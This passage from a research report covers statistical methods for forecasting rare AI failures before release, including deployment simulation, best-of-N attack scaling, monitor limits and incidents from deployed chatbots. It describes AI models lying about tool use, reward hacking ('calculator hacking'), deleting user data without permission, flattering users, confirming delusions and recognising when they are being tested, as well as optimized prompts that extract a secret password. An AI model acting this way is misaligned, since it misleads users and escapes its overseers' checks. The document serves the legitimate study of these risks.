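The forecasts in the red-team experiment tended to be too high, and the overestimate grew the further they extrapolated. Schwarzer and Niekum explain this by showing that fitting a line to ten points overestimates the highest score on average, even when the true tail is perfectly straight. The size of the bias depends only on how many points are fitted and how much larger the deployment is than the test.

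| Deployment size relative to the test | Average overestimate of the highest score | Equivalent error in deployment size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.79 | 2.2 times |
| 100 times | 1.53 | 4.6 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.26 | 9.6 times |

The unit in the middle column is how much the score rises when the number of queries grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. On average, a forecast for a deployment 100 times the size of the test is therefore the right answer for one 460 times the size of the test. In the worked example, the true $Q_p(100{,}000)$ is 0.017, but the average forecast score from 1,000 test queries corresponds to 0.059. Schwarzer and Niekum simulated the procedure a million times for each size, and the results closely matched their theory.

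Part of the bias comes from the direction of the fit. The method fits a line that predicts the logarithm of the share from the score, then inverts it to predict scores. Random scatter in the ten scores makes the fitted line too shallow, so the inverted line is too steep and the predicted score climbs too quickly.

Schwarzer and Niekum call this bias safety-favorable, which is fair for a release decision where underestimates are the main worry. The bias is less helpful when a forecast is used to show that a model is safe enough to release, since it will sometimes hold back a model that would have passed. Fitting more points reduces the bias, which reaches zero at about 100 points when the deployment is ten times the size of the test. But a wider fit includes more ordinary queries, so it depends more on the tail being straight.

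The logarithm of the tail probability may not fall in a straight line as the score rises. For a normal distribution it curves downward, even though the distribution's maxima converge to the Gumbel shape. If scores are normal, the top 1% start at 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and the top 0.1% at 3.09. Extending a line through these two points puts the start of the top one in a million at 5.38, but the true value is 4.75. A score of 5.38 or higher occurs about once in 27 million queries. If the tail is heavier than exponential, it curves the other way and the method underestimates extreme scores.

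Schwarzer and Niekum also scored up to 600,000 real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection, on properties such as the reply's length, its toxicity, and the probability that a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, would open its reply with an offensive word. They then forecast from samples of 5,000 to samples of 50,000. The bias alone should have produced an average error of 0.79 units. The observed errors ranged from −0.66 to 2.46, and the forecasts were too high for four of the five scores. For three of those four, Schwarzer and Niekum think the highest scores were approaching an upper limit, which the forecast line exceeded. These scores are mostly not elicitation probabilities, but they are good evidence that one tail shape doesn't fit every property of real traffic.

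### A failure mode that the test set lacks

The method can also forecast far too little. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to a special kind that nearly always defeats the model's refusals, such as a prompt with an unusual string of characters at the end. The chance that a test of $m$ queries contains none of them while a deployment of $n$ contains at least one is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big] \approx e^{-m\varepsilon}\big(1-e^{-n\varepsilon}\big),$$

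where $\varepsilon$ is the share of such queries. For 1,000 test queries and a million in deployment, it is about 90%. The ten highest test scores then come entirely from ordinary queries, and the line through them describes how ordinary queries get worse with scale. It contains no information about the special kind.

Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a small language model that holds a secret password and is told never to reveal it. Most prompts were moderately clever attempts to extract the password, and a few ended in strings that an optimization program had found by trial and error. In one illustration, the forecast probability that the worst prompt would leak the password was 0.35, but the actual probability was 0.93. They designed the mixture to make the forecast fail, and none of the scores from real conversations showed a clear sign of this problem. How often it arises naturally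 is unknown.

Developers can look for failures directly by optimizing prompts or by fine-tuning the model to show the behavior. Jones and colleagues note that an optimizer can find a failure so rare that no user will ever trigger it, and can miss types of failure it wasn't set up to search for.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. They split a pool of prompts at random into a small test set and a larger mock deployment, fit the line on the test set, and compare its forecast with the actual worst prompts in the mock deployment. They use the squared error as a training loss, which they call the forecastability loss. They draw a new split at every step, because with a fixed split the model learns to raise its scores on the particular test prompts.

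Training on the loss alone can make a model predictable by making it worse. In the password example, training without a safeguard brought the forecast for the worst prompt to 0.978 and the actual value to 0.983, so the forecast became accurate but the model leaked slightly more than before. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block every change that would raise a prompt's risk, and they penalize drift from the original model.

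With those safeguards, they trained Qwen3-0.6B on 33 passwords and tested it on seven others. Each test set had 44 prompts and each mock deployment had 891. Training with the forecastability loss reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold. Training the model directly not to leak, or correcting the original model's forecasts with a fitted formula, reduced it less than 20-fold. Both kinds of training lowered the worst leak probability by about 40 powers of ten. The forecastability loss changed the model's behavior on ordinary prompts over 100 times less than the direct training did.

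The benefit was much smaller on Qwen3-8B, where the squared error fell by a factor of 1.4 in three runs. This larger model's forecasts had been more accurate to begin with. In a second experiment, a program learned to cross a small grid without stepping on traps, and layouts full of traps were rare. The forecastability loss alone improved forecasts 14-fold, and direct training improved them 15-fold. After a fitted correction, the improvements were 52-fold and 26-fold, respectively.

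A more basic limit than the small size of the experiments is that this method needs examples of the failure it is meant to prevent. The training pool contained the same kind of optimized attack that appeared in the test on new passwords. For a failure that nobody has found, there would be nothing to put in the pool. A developer who already has examples of a rare failure can train against it directly, which worked just as well for safety in the password experiment. Once the worst leak probability is 40 powers of ten lower, the accuracy of a forecast for it hardly matters in practice. The method's main advantage was that it changed the model less in other ways.

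Schwarzer and Niekum's work also comes closest to an independent test of the Gumbel-tail method, but it doesn't replicate the original experiment on dangerous topics. They used the password game instead because that experiment isn't public and repeating it would have meant releasing material that could be misused.

### Many attempts at the same query

Jones and colleagues' forecasts assume one response per query, or a fixed elicitation probability for each query. People who get a refusal can try again, and the chance that all $k$ attempts fail, $(1-p)^k$, shrinks exponentially with $k$. The query with a probability of 0.065 in the worked example would have a 99.9% chance of eliciting the behavior at least once in 100 attempts.

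Earlier studies found that when a model gets many attempts at math problems, or attackers get many attempts at harmful requests, the average failure rate after $k$ attempts falls as a power law, roughly $k^{-b}$. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed that the failure rate for each individual problem or request falls exponentially. The average follows a power law because a small share of queries have extremely low success rates.

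Suppose elicitation probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after $k$ attempts is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

so 10% of requests still fail after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. If every request had an elicitation probability of one half, 0.2% would fail after 9 attempts and practically none after 99. The easy requests drop out early, and the average then depends on the stubborn ones, of which there are always some left. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, and that under mild conditions the reverse holds too.

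This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with attacks succeeding faster than any power law predicts. All 159 requests succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no group of highly resistant requests to slow the average.

The power law that Jones and colleagues use for the worst query depends on the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, while the power law for repeated attempts depends on those with the lowest. A test set can therefore be informative about one and not the other. Repeated attempts are hard to extrapolate because many queries show no success in a small sample of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues count these queries and choose a distribution of success rates that would produce the same share of them. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the averages, or the same accuracy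 with 100 to 10,000 times less computing.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a related model. It treats each query's success probability as a draw from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, and estimates the two parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from a small number of attempts per query. The average success rate after $N$ attempts is then

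$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{B}(\alpha,\,\beta+N)}{\mathrm{B}(\alpha,\,\beta)},$$

where $\mathrm{B}$ is the Beta function. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ this reduces to the even spread above. A Beta distribution gives no weight to queries that can never succeed, so the formula always approaches 100% eventually. If the model would refuse some requests however often someone repeated them, the forecast for a large $N$ will be too high.

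### The distance from a test to a day of use

Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion responses a day means extrapolating over six powers of ten. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over at most three, because measuring the true answer for a larger deployment would take millions or billions of queries. They argue that the remaining distance is only a little more extrapolation on a plot with logarithmic axes. But the bias that Schwarzer and Niekum describe grows by about 0.73 units with each further power of ten. At six powers it reaches about 4.5, so even if the tail were perfectly straight, the average forecast would be correct for a deployment about 86 times larger than the real one. If the tail curves, the fitted line could also drift further from it over the additional three powers of ten.

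The test queries and the mock deployments in these experiments came from the same pool, which one model wrote from one set of instructions. Real attackers change their methods when they see what fails, and customers find new uses for models as the models improve. Jones and colleagues leave such changes to later work. They suggest building test sets from past usage and updating the forecast during deployment. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability among recent queries and refit the line as new ones arrive, to estimate how much longer the service can run at low risk. The developer would also not have to extrapolate as far, since a day's traffic is a far larger sample than any test set.

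## Forecasts checked against live traffic

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only against mock deployments, while OpenAI has compared forecasts with what its models did in public use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the forecasting method, called deployment simulation. The developer replays a sample of recent conversations with an unreleased model and uses the share of bad replies as the forecast, without extrapolation.

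### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit on the new replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions that the judge will follow for each kind, and count how often each one occurs.
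5. After release, run the same judges on live conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The judges have to stay the same between steps 4 and 5, because a stricter judge would find more misbehavior even if the model behaved identically.

Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the rate of some misbehavior when model $X$ answers messages from conversations with model $Y$, and let $r(X)$ be the rate in live use of $X$. GPT-5.2 preceded GPT-5.4 in the study, so the forecast of $r(5.4)$ is $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$. The new model writes only the last reply in each conversation, after the old model's earlier replies, and no user responds to the new reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve their estimates.

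The sample contained about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying information. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI improve its models with their data. People may well save their more sensitive requests for temporary chats, so the rates might not hold for all of ChatGPT.

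The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven are harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing tool results. For these, the judge also read the model's reasoning.

### The timing of the GPT-5.4 forecasts

The researchers already had the live results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when they made forecasts for those models. They call the GPT-5.4 forecasts "outcome-blinded", though only the first set, registered on 6 March 2026, came before the model's release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April, about six weeks after the release. According to Williams and colleagues, nobody on the team looked at the live results until the next day. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often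 AI models will fail* correctly reports that the team locked in its estimates before looking at usage data, but doesn't mention that the model was already public when the team registered the revised set.

The team compared its forecasts with two simpler ones. One assumes that each kind of misbehavior will stay as common as it was with the previous model. The other is based on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts tests, which consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and cover only nine of the harmful-content categories. After seeing the results, the researchers found two errors that had made the simulation look better. They had made a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates, which they fixed, and they had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies when it was 267.7.

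The table gives the probability of a result at least as favorable to the simulation as the observed one, if the simulation were no better than the simpler forecast.

| Forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, results unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the results | 0.66 | 0.047 |

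None of the three versions clearly improves on assuming that nothing will change. The last figure in the right-hand column is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it shouldn't count as confirmation because they made the final corrections after seeing the results.

### How close the forecasts came

The simulation was best at predicting whether a kind of misbehavior would become more or less common. In the categories that Challenging Prompts covers, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across the three releases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were in extremism, where no model failed any test prompt, so the scores couldn't show a change. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation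 was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. Only four of the 13 large changes were for GPT-5.4, so most of the evidence for the 92% figure is retrospective.

The forecast rates were also close to the live ones. Across the 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three releases), the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

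The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehavior are over 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that ranks the common kinds above the rare ones will correlate well with the live rates. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

The table shows some of these figures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

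| Misbehavior | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 live | GPT-5.2 live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 22.6 | 17.6 | 45.0 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast $p$ against the $K$ cases that the judge found in $N$ live replies:

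$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\Big].$$

Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better than the old rates in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average, which explains the 0.66. Common behaviors affect this score most. The simulation's large gain on lying about tools almost exactly cancels its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

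Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the old rates in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine. Large changes matter most for a release decision, but the old rate is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in those 11 categories. A developer also can't know before release which categories will change that much, and has only the forecasts. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast rates at least 1.5 times higher or lower than GPT-5.2's live rates in eight categories, and five of those then moved in the forecast direction.

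The errors also lean toward underestimates. Twelve of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low, including eight of the 11 for harmful content.

A forecast can closely match the live rate even when both miscount harm. If the judge wrongly flags five harmless replies in every 100,000, it will probably do so both before and after release, so the two rates would match partly because they contain the same mistakes. For the rarest categories, those mistakes could make up most of the count.

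### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for what Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic but acted as though it had searched for something. They class this as reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training in a way the developers didn't intend. Each case is minor, but it misleads the user about where an answer came from. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. At a billion responses a day, the forecast rate would mean 17,000 cases daily, and the observed rate would mean 352,000.

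A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the live service or because users send different messages to the new model. The researchers separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The first ratio on the right compares the same model in the same replay software on old and new conversations, so it measures the effect of changed traffic. The second compares replayed and live replies to the same traffic, so it measures the effect of the replay. These effects can offset each other. If one ratio were 2 and the other 0.5, the forecast would match the live rate despite both effects.

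Changes in traffic alone would have made no forecast wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. This implies that even on GPT-5.4's own conversations, the replay produced calculator hacking less than an eighth as often as the live service did. Williams and colleagues suspect that such errors arose mainly because they generated the replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since fixed.

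Traffic changes matter too. Many of the rates varied more from week to week within one release than between releases, although OpenAI also updated system prompts during those weeks. The researchers had drawn conversations from a long period and now think using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

Calculator hacking is also the only evidence that the audit can find a new kind of misbehavior. Williams and colleagues report that an audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 would have caught the behavior before release. They acknowledge that this evidence is limited because it concerns one fairly common behavior that they already knew about when they ran the test.

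The forecast for GPT-5.4 was that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 live replies, and the audit of live traffic found no new kinds. A behavior at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit's support for the forecast depends on the assumption that it catches every new kind that appears at least ten times. Even if it does, a behavior just below the limit could occur about 28,000 times in a billion replies a day.

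### Whether the model can tell that it is in a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a test understate how often the model will misbehave in deployment. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model each complete transcript and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They also had a monitor search the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. Finally, they checked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how the model's overseers work or what they will reward.

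| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding problems) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

Features such as exam-style questions made the tests easy to spot. Most of the live conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests seem to have come from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

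The 26.80% figure for scheming comes almost entirely from one of the 15 tests in that group. About 6,000 of the 10,000 samples were from a test that gives the model a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation, and the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 43.68% of those 6,000. The model's reasoning never mentioned one in eight of the other tests.

The replayed conversations are much closer to real use than the tests are. But the first measure shows only that similar shares of live and replayed conversations look like tests, and a model might still tell a replay from a live conversation. The other two measures depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, so they would miss any awareness of being tested that it doesn't write down. An average over ordinary chats could also hide a problem in the few conversations where a model could do serious harm, because those probably resemble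 tests more than most chats do.

Researchers can also try to make the tests they write more realistic. Ivanov says in a forum comment that his own tests for scheming, called LURE, are indistinguishable from production data.

### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Replay is much harder for a model that acts on a computer. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and many of the results depend on files and services that have since changed. The developer can't let an unreleased model act on live systems either, because it could do the damage the test is meant to predict.

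Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could see the original conversation. If a command needed only the code, the model could run it on a copy of the files from that time. It could also look up past tool results and had read-only access to network services.

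To measure realism, OpenAI showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real ending and a simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, where guessing would give 50%. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehavior were, in its words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones.

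A better judge may still detect a difference. OpenAI later simulated tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, and used Sol itself as the judge. Sol chose the simulated ending 42% of the time, according to its system card, the safety document OpenAI publishes with a release. The original conversation also becomes less useful to the simulator as the new model's behavior diverges from the old one's, so the method is probably least reliable for the models that behave most differently.

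### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI now publishes some of these forecasts. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecasts harassment in about 56 per 100,000 replies before any filters outside the model, and describes the method as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. The GPT-5.6 card forecasts 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two numbers aren't comparable because the replay software changed significantly in between. The same change prevented OpenAI from fairly checking its GPT-5.5 forecasts against live use, although the ability to check forecasts after release is one of the method's main attractions.

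The GPT-5.6 forecasts compare one simulation with another, which cancels any error that affects both models equally. OpenAI expected GPT-5.6 Sol to produce about as much harmful content overall as GPT-5.5, but 40% more disallowed sexual content and 40% fewer bad responses about mental health. It tested each category at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed. A replay of GPT-5.5's own traffic had a median error of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior.

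The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking. This result is less reassuring because the GPT-5.4 forecast was inaccurate, although OpenAI has improved the software since then.

For internal coding tasks, OpenAI rates misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 actions are ones that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The GPT-5.5 card gives a rate of 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. In simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took more level 3 actions than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use. This is a rough check of the simulation on a kind of behavior that the ChatGPT study didn't cover.

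Outside commentators paid most attention to these coding results. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that many of the observations came from deployment simulation. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi welcomes the disclosure but sees the model's overeagerness and lying as both a practical and a long-term problem.

These forecasts can only include what the monitor flags. The monitor caught 97.6% of known level 3 cases in repeated checks of 21 real transcripts. To test it on unfamiliar misbehavior, OpenAI removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or higher, but fewer than half at level 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases at levels 3 and 4, so they would probably miss more than half the cases of a serious new misbehavior unless they also checked lower levels.

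For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted about half as many higher-severity flags as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's system card also reports that its monitorability, roughly how much a monitor can learn from the model's reasoning, is lower than Sol's. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehavior being harder to detect.

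### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside a company can't replay its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested forecasts made from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum also used. It contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, when its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to publish their chats. The team replayed 100,000 of them with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from recent ChatGPT traffic. They also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehavior 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

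Outside testers usually can't see a model's full reasoning. For misaligned behavior, hiding the reasoning from the judge raised the average error from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study, added two more OpenAI models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the live rate, which is close enough to tell common misbehavior from rare but not to predict how many cases a service will have. The old conversations elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about its live rate, even though people wrote them before the behavior existed. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to tool use and longer tasks, which isn't surprising because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

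Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They gave each model 10,000 prompts and had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in a comparison by Anthropic researchers, which used Petri, a tool that stages invented conversations to bring out serious misbehavior such as deception or undermining oversight. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

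Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement. Ordinary chats may reveal a general trait of a model that also predicts serious misbehavior, or Petri's overall scores may depend mostly on common faults such as made-up facts. In the second case, we could learn little from either ranking about rare catastrophic failures. The judge may also have favored models from its own company, although another OpenAI model, o3, gave almost the same ranking.

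### Failures too rare for a replay

Replay can reveal only failures that occur in the sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a simulation of one million is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 0.095,$$

or about 10%. At a billion responses a day, a failure that occurs in one response in 10 million would happen about 100 times a day.

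A single case may not be enough, since Williams and colleagues assumed only that their audit would notice anything that occurred ten times. To have the same 99.5% chance of producing ten cases of a one-in-10-million failure, the simulation would need about 200 million conversations, over 150 times as many as the whole study used. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages, a rate at which failures would still occur 5,000 times a day.

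Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias, as importance sampling does for responses. That would help only if the old conversations can trigger the failure. When a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, such as operate a new tool, nobody has had the conversations in which that ability could cause harm.

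## What has been observed in deployed systems

Developers can also count how often a released model has already shown a behavior. A few of these counts cover more than a million conversations. Most other public evidence consists of individual cases, and many of the cases companies disclosed in 2026 happened during training or testing.

### Conversations that could distort a user's judgment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgments that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. Language models, rather than people, read the transcripts to protect privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus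 4.5 then rated each risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe.

A severe risk of distorted beliefs means Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information. In some of these conversations, Claude told users that ordinary events proved someone was stalking them. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written for them.

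| What the researchers counted | Share of conversations | Cases a day in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that a user's beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| A user in a severely vulnerable state | About 0.3% | 300,000 |

Sharma and colleagues chose 100 million conversations a day as a cautious figure for a large chatbot. Sampling error hardly affects these rates, since the 95% interval for the second row is 0.045% to 0.052%. Errors by the judge, Opus 4.5, matter more. Its ratings were within one level of the human rating over 95% of the time, but a moderate case rated as severe would also count as within one level. The researchers grouped 7,200 conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorted beliefs, and the 0.076% rate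 for severe risk implies about 1,140 severe cases. If the 7,200 are all such conversations in the sample, about 6,000 were moderate. Overrating one in ten of those would account for more than half of the severe cases.

Other errors make the counts too low. The first filter missed about one in ten relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues treat their figures for actual harm as a probable lower bound because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

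The risk depends on the topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of the sample. A chatbot that people use mainly to discuss their private lives would probably have many more cases per million conversations.

A test of one message and one reply would also miss much of this behavior. The clearest examples of Claude endorsing a persecution story ran 30 to 50 exchanges or more, and in most groups of such conversations the risk grew as the conversation continued. The elicitation probability for the opening message could be close to zero even if the fortieth reply is very likely to confirm a delusion.

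### Counting replies, users and tasks

If GPT-5.4 gave a billion responses a day, the live rates that Williams and colleagues measured would mean 634,000 cases of harassment and 46,000 of extremism daily. These counts include any harmless replies that the judge wrongly flagged.

A rate also depends on how researchers define the behavior. The judge for GPT-5.4 found fabricated facts in about 0.32% of replies. Sharma and colleagues include fabricated information in their most severe category, but found that category in only 0.076% of conversations, even though a conversation usually contains several replies. Claude may fabricate less than GPT-5.4, but the two judges probably also counted different things.

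At the 0.01% rate in the GPT-5.5 system card, a million coding tasks would include 100 serious unrequested actions. That rate comes from use by OpenAI employees, who may supervise an agent more closely than most customers do or give it wider access to company systems, so the rate in public use could be higher or lower.

### A million people in crisis

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts, or about 1.25 million messages a day at the mid-2025 rate of 2.5 billion.

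These figures describe users' messages, and ChatGPT may have answered nearly all of them well. But they show how a low failure rate in a rare situation can still produce many failures. Suppose one in 1,000 replies to messages about suicide is harmful. That would be 1,250 harmful replies a day, but a test would need about two million random messages to produce one on average. A test of 1,000 random messages would have a 39% chance of including even one message about suicide.

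OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Automated judges found that it responded as OpenAI intended in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate for real messages about suicide. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are hard to detect because they are so rare, and that small differences in method can change the figures considerably.

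### Bing, Gemini and the missing denominator

In February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of users access to a new chatbot in its Bing search engine. Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, talked to it for about two hours. The chatbot wrote that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Other users published threats and insults from the same chatbot.

Roose had pushed the chatbot away from ordinary topics, partly by asking about its hidden, darker side. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and it limited users to five questions per session. It also said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The behavior may therefore have been rare across all conversations but fairly common in long, probing ones. Microsoft did not publish how often it occurred in either case.

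In November 2024, a graduate student in Michigan was using Google's Gemini for homework about the problems of older adults when it replied that he was a burden on society and should die. The student didn't appear to have provoked it. Google called the reply nonsensical, acknowledged that it broke the company's policies, and said it had acted to prevent similar replies. The case shows that Gemini could produce such a message during ordinary homework help, but it is very little evidence of how often this happens.

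If a model gives $N$ replies, a share $p$ of them show the behavior, and a share $r$ of the people who see it make it public, the expected number of public reports is

$$N \times p \times r.$$

One report therefore suggests that $p$ is about $1/(Nr)$, but outsiders usually know neither $N$ nor $r$, and invented values that seem plausible can give very different estimates. With 10 billion replies and one recipient in ten reporting the behavior, a single report would suggest a rate of one in a billion. With a billion replies and one recipient in 1,000 reporting it, the estimate would be one in a million.

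The share of people who report a failure also varies with the kind of failure. A message telling a student to die spreads quickly, while a slightly wrong dose in an otherwise sensible answer may never become public. Counting news stories would therefore exaggerate the share of failures that are shocking and obvious.

OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, summarizes reports from several developers that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission. OpenAI's simulation had predicted that this sort of action would become more common. The reports make the prediction more credible, but they can't confirm the size of the increase because nobody has published how many tasks GPT-5.6 completed without deleting anything.

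Some people provoke a chatbot just to see what it will do, and their published results can make a behavior look more common than it is for everyone else. But their queries are still part of real use and matter for the worst-query risk.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered everyone

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version praised users excessively and endorsed bad ideas. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after finishing the release.

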